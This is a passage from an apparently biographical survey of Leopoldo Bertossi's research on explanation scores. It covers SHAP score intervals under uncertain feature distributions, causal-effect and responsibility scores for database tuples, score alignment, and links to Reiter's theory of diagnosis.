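The choice of distribution remained a problem. Cifuentes and colleagues illustrate it with a classifier that accepts an input if at most one of its three features, x, y and z, is 1. For the input (0, 0, 0), suppose x and y are each 1 in half the population. If z is 1 in three quarters of the population, z scores 0.25 and x and y each score 0.1875, so z ranks first. With the same classifier and input, if z is 1 in only one quarter of the population, z scores about 0.08 and x and y each score about 0.15, so z ranks last.

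They respond by giving each feature a range of scores instead of a single number. They set an interval for how common each feature is, then find the lowest and highest SHAP scores that those intervals allow. Both extremes occur when every frequency is at an end of its interval, so only those combinations need checking. But n features have 2ⁿ such combinations, and they prove that deciding whether the score can reach a given value is NP-complete even for decision trees. They note that these ranges resemble the ones Arenas, Bertossi and Chomicki gave for totals in inconsistent databases.

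They tested the idea on California housing data with eight features, using a decision tree that predicted whether house values in an area were above average. To simulate uncertainty, they estimated the feature frequencies from samples of different sizes. Even with samples of 12.8% of the data, the full ranking of features depended on the chosen distribution in 10 of the 20 cases. With samples of 6.4%, the top three features were uncertain in four of the 20. The experiment was small and reduced every feature to 0 or 1, but it suggests that a single list of SHAP scores can look more certain than it is.

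### Back to databases, 2025–26

In his latest papers, Bertossi has mostly returned to explanations in databases and tried to relate the various scores to one another. Azúa and Bertossi extended the causal-effect score to any probability distribution over tuples, so it can account for correlated data or sources of varying reliability. They also argue that it suits numerical queries better than responsibility does. Responsibility reflects only whether deleting a tuple changes a total, while the causal effect also reflects by how much.

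Azúa and Bertossi (2025) ask when different scores rank tuples in compatible orders, in *Causality-Based Scores Alignment in Explainable Data Management*. They call this "alignment", which here has nothing to do with aligning AI with human aims. One of their examples fits the question about phones and cars. If Ana has one phone and two cars, and Bruno has two phones and four cars, responsibility and causal effect both rank each of Ana's cars above each of Bruno's, but the Shapley value ranks Bruno's above Ana's. For queries that use no table twice, they find that responsibility and causal effect are certain to agree only if all the tables share all their variables, or if no two tables share any. With other queries, the two scores can disagree when some tuples are exogenous. Which score is used can therefore affect the ranking, and they say there is still no agreed basis for choosing one.

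Bertossi and Pardal asked what is enough to produce an answer, instead of what would remove it. They score a tuple 1/m, where m is the size of the smallest set that contains the tuple, is enough for a "yes", and has no unnecessary tuples. In the network, the direct link scores 1, the links on the two-link route score 1/2, and those on the longest route score 1/3, which fits intuition better than scoring every link 1/3. Repairs help here too, because tuples that survive in every repair, such as Bob's membership and vote in the committee example, play no part in the answer. One can find these tuples once and leave them out of every later explanation.

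In the May 2026 paper, Bertossi returns to Reiter's theory of diagnosis. In his first example of a diagnosis, an "and" gate feeds an "or" gate, and the circuit outputs 0 when it should output 1. A faulty "or" gate would explain the error, but a faulty "and" gate alone would not, so the "or" gate has responsibility 1 and the "and" gate 0. To explain a classifier the same way, Bertossi treats its label as an error and looks for the input values responsible. This connection provides a way to rank possible faults in diagnosis and established algorithms for research on causes. He says that he has "barely started to scratch the surface" of it, and the paper relies mainly on small examples.

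### His views on explanation

Bertossi and his 2020 co-authors say that explanations are needed because classifiers now make decisions that affect people's lives. But the explanations have limits. In one of the paper's examples, Alice would get her loan if she were five years older and had no recent credit inquiries. That tells her something about the decision, but she can't act on all of it. Azúa and Bertossi add that the causes in their work relate a query's input to its output inside the computer, and don't describe cause and effect in the world.

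He has argued most consistently for using knowledge of the subject matter. If every combination of feature values is equally likely, a customer aged 20 or under with an overdraft above $50 million counts as much as any other. Bertossi proposes ruling out such combinations with constraints like those in databases, giving them probability zero and rescaling the rest. However, this generally makes features dependent on each other, and the fast methods for SHAP assume independence. Another approach uses answer-set programming, which he had used for database repairs. In a later survey with the same main title, *Score-Based Explanations in Data Management and Machine Learning*, Bertossi (2021) applies it to counterfactual changes in a classifier's input.

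Bertossi has written less about fairness and trust, at least in these papers, though his profile lists "Causality and Fairness in Data Science" among his research areas. It also lists "Data Quality and Explainable AI", a 2020 article with Floris Geerts that combines his older and newer subjects.

Bertossi also thinks that researchers still need to establish what a good explanation is. Shapley derived his formula from conditions that a fair division should meet. Bertossi suggests that starting instead from conditions that a good explanation should meet might lead to a new score. In the same paper he says that explainable AI will become more relevant as governments legislate on transparency and fairness, but he doesn't say what the rules should be. He appears not to have commented publicly on catastrophic risks from AI.
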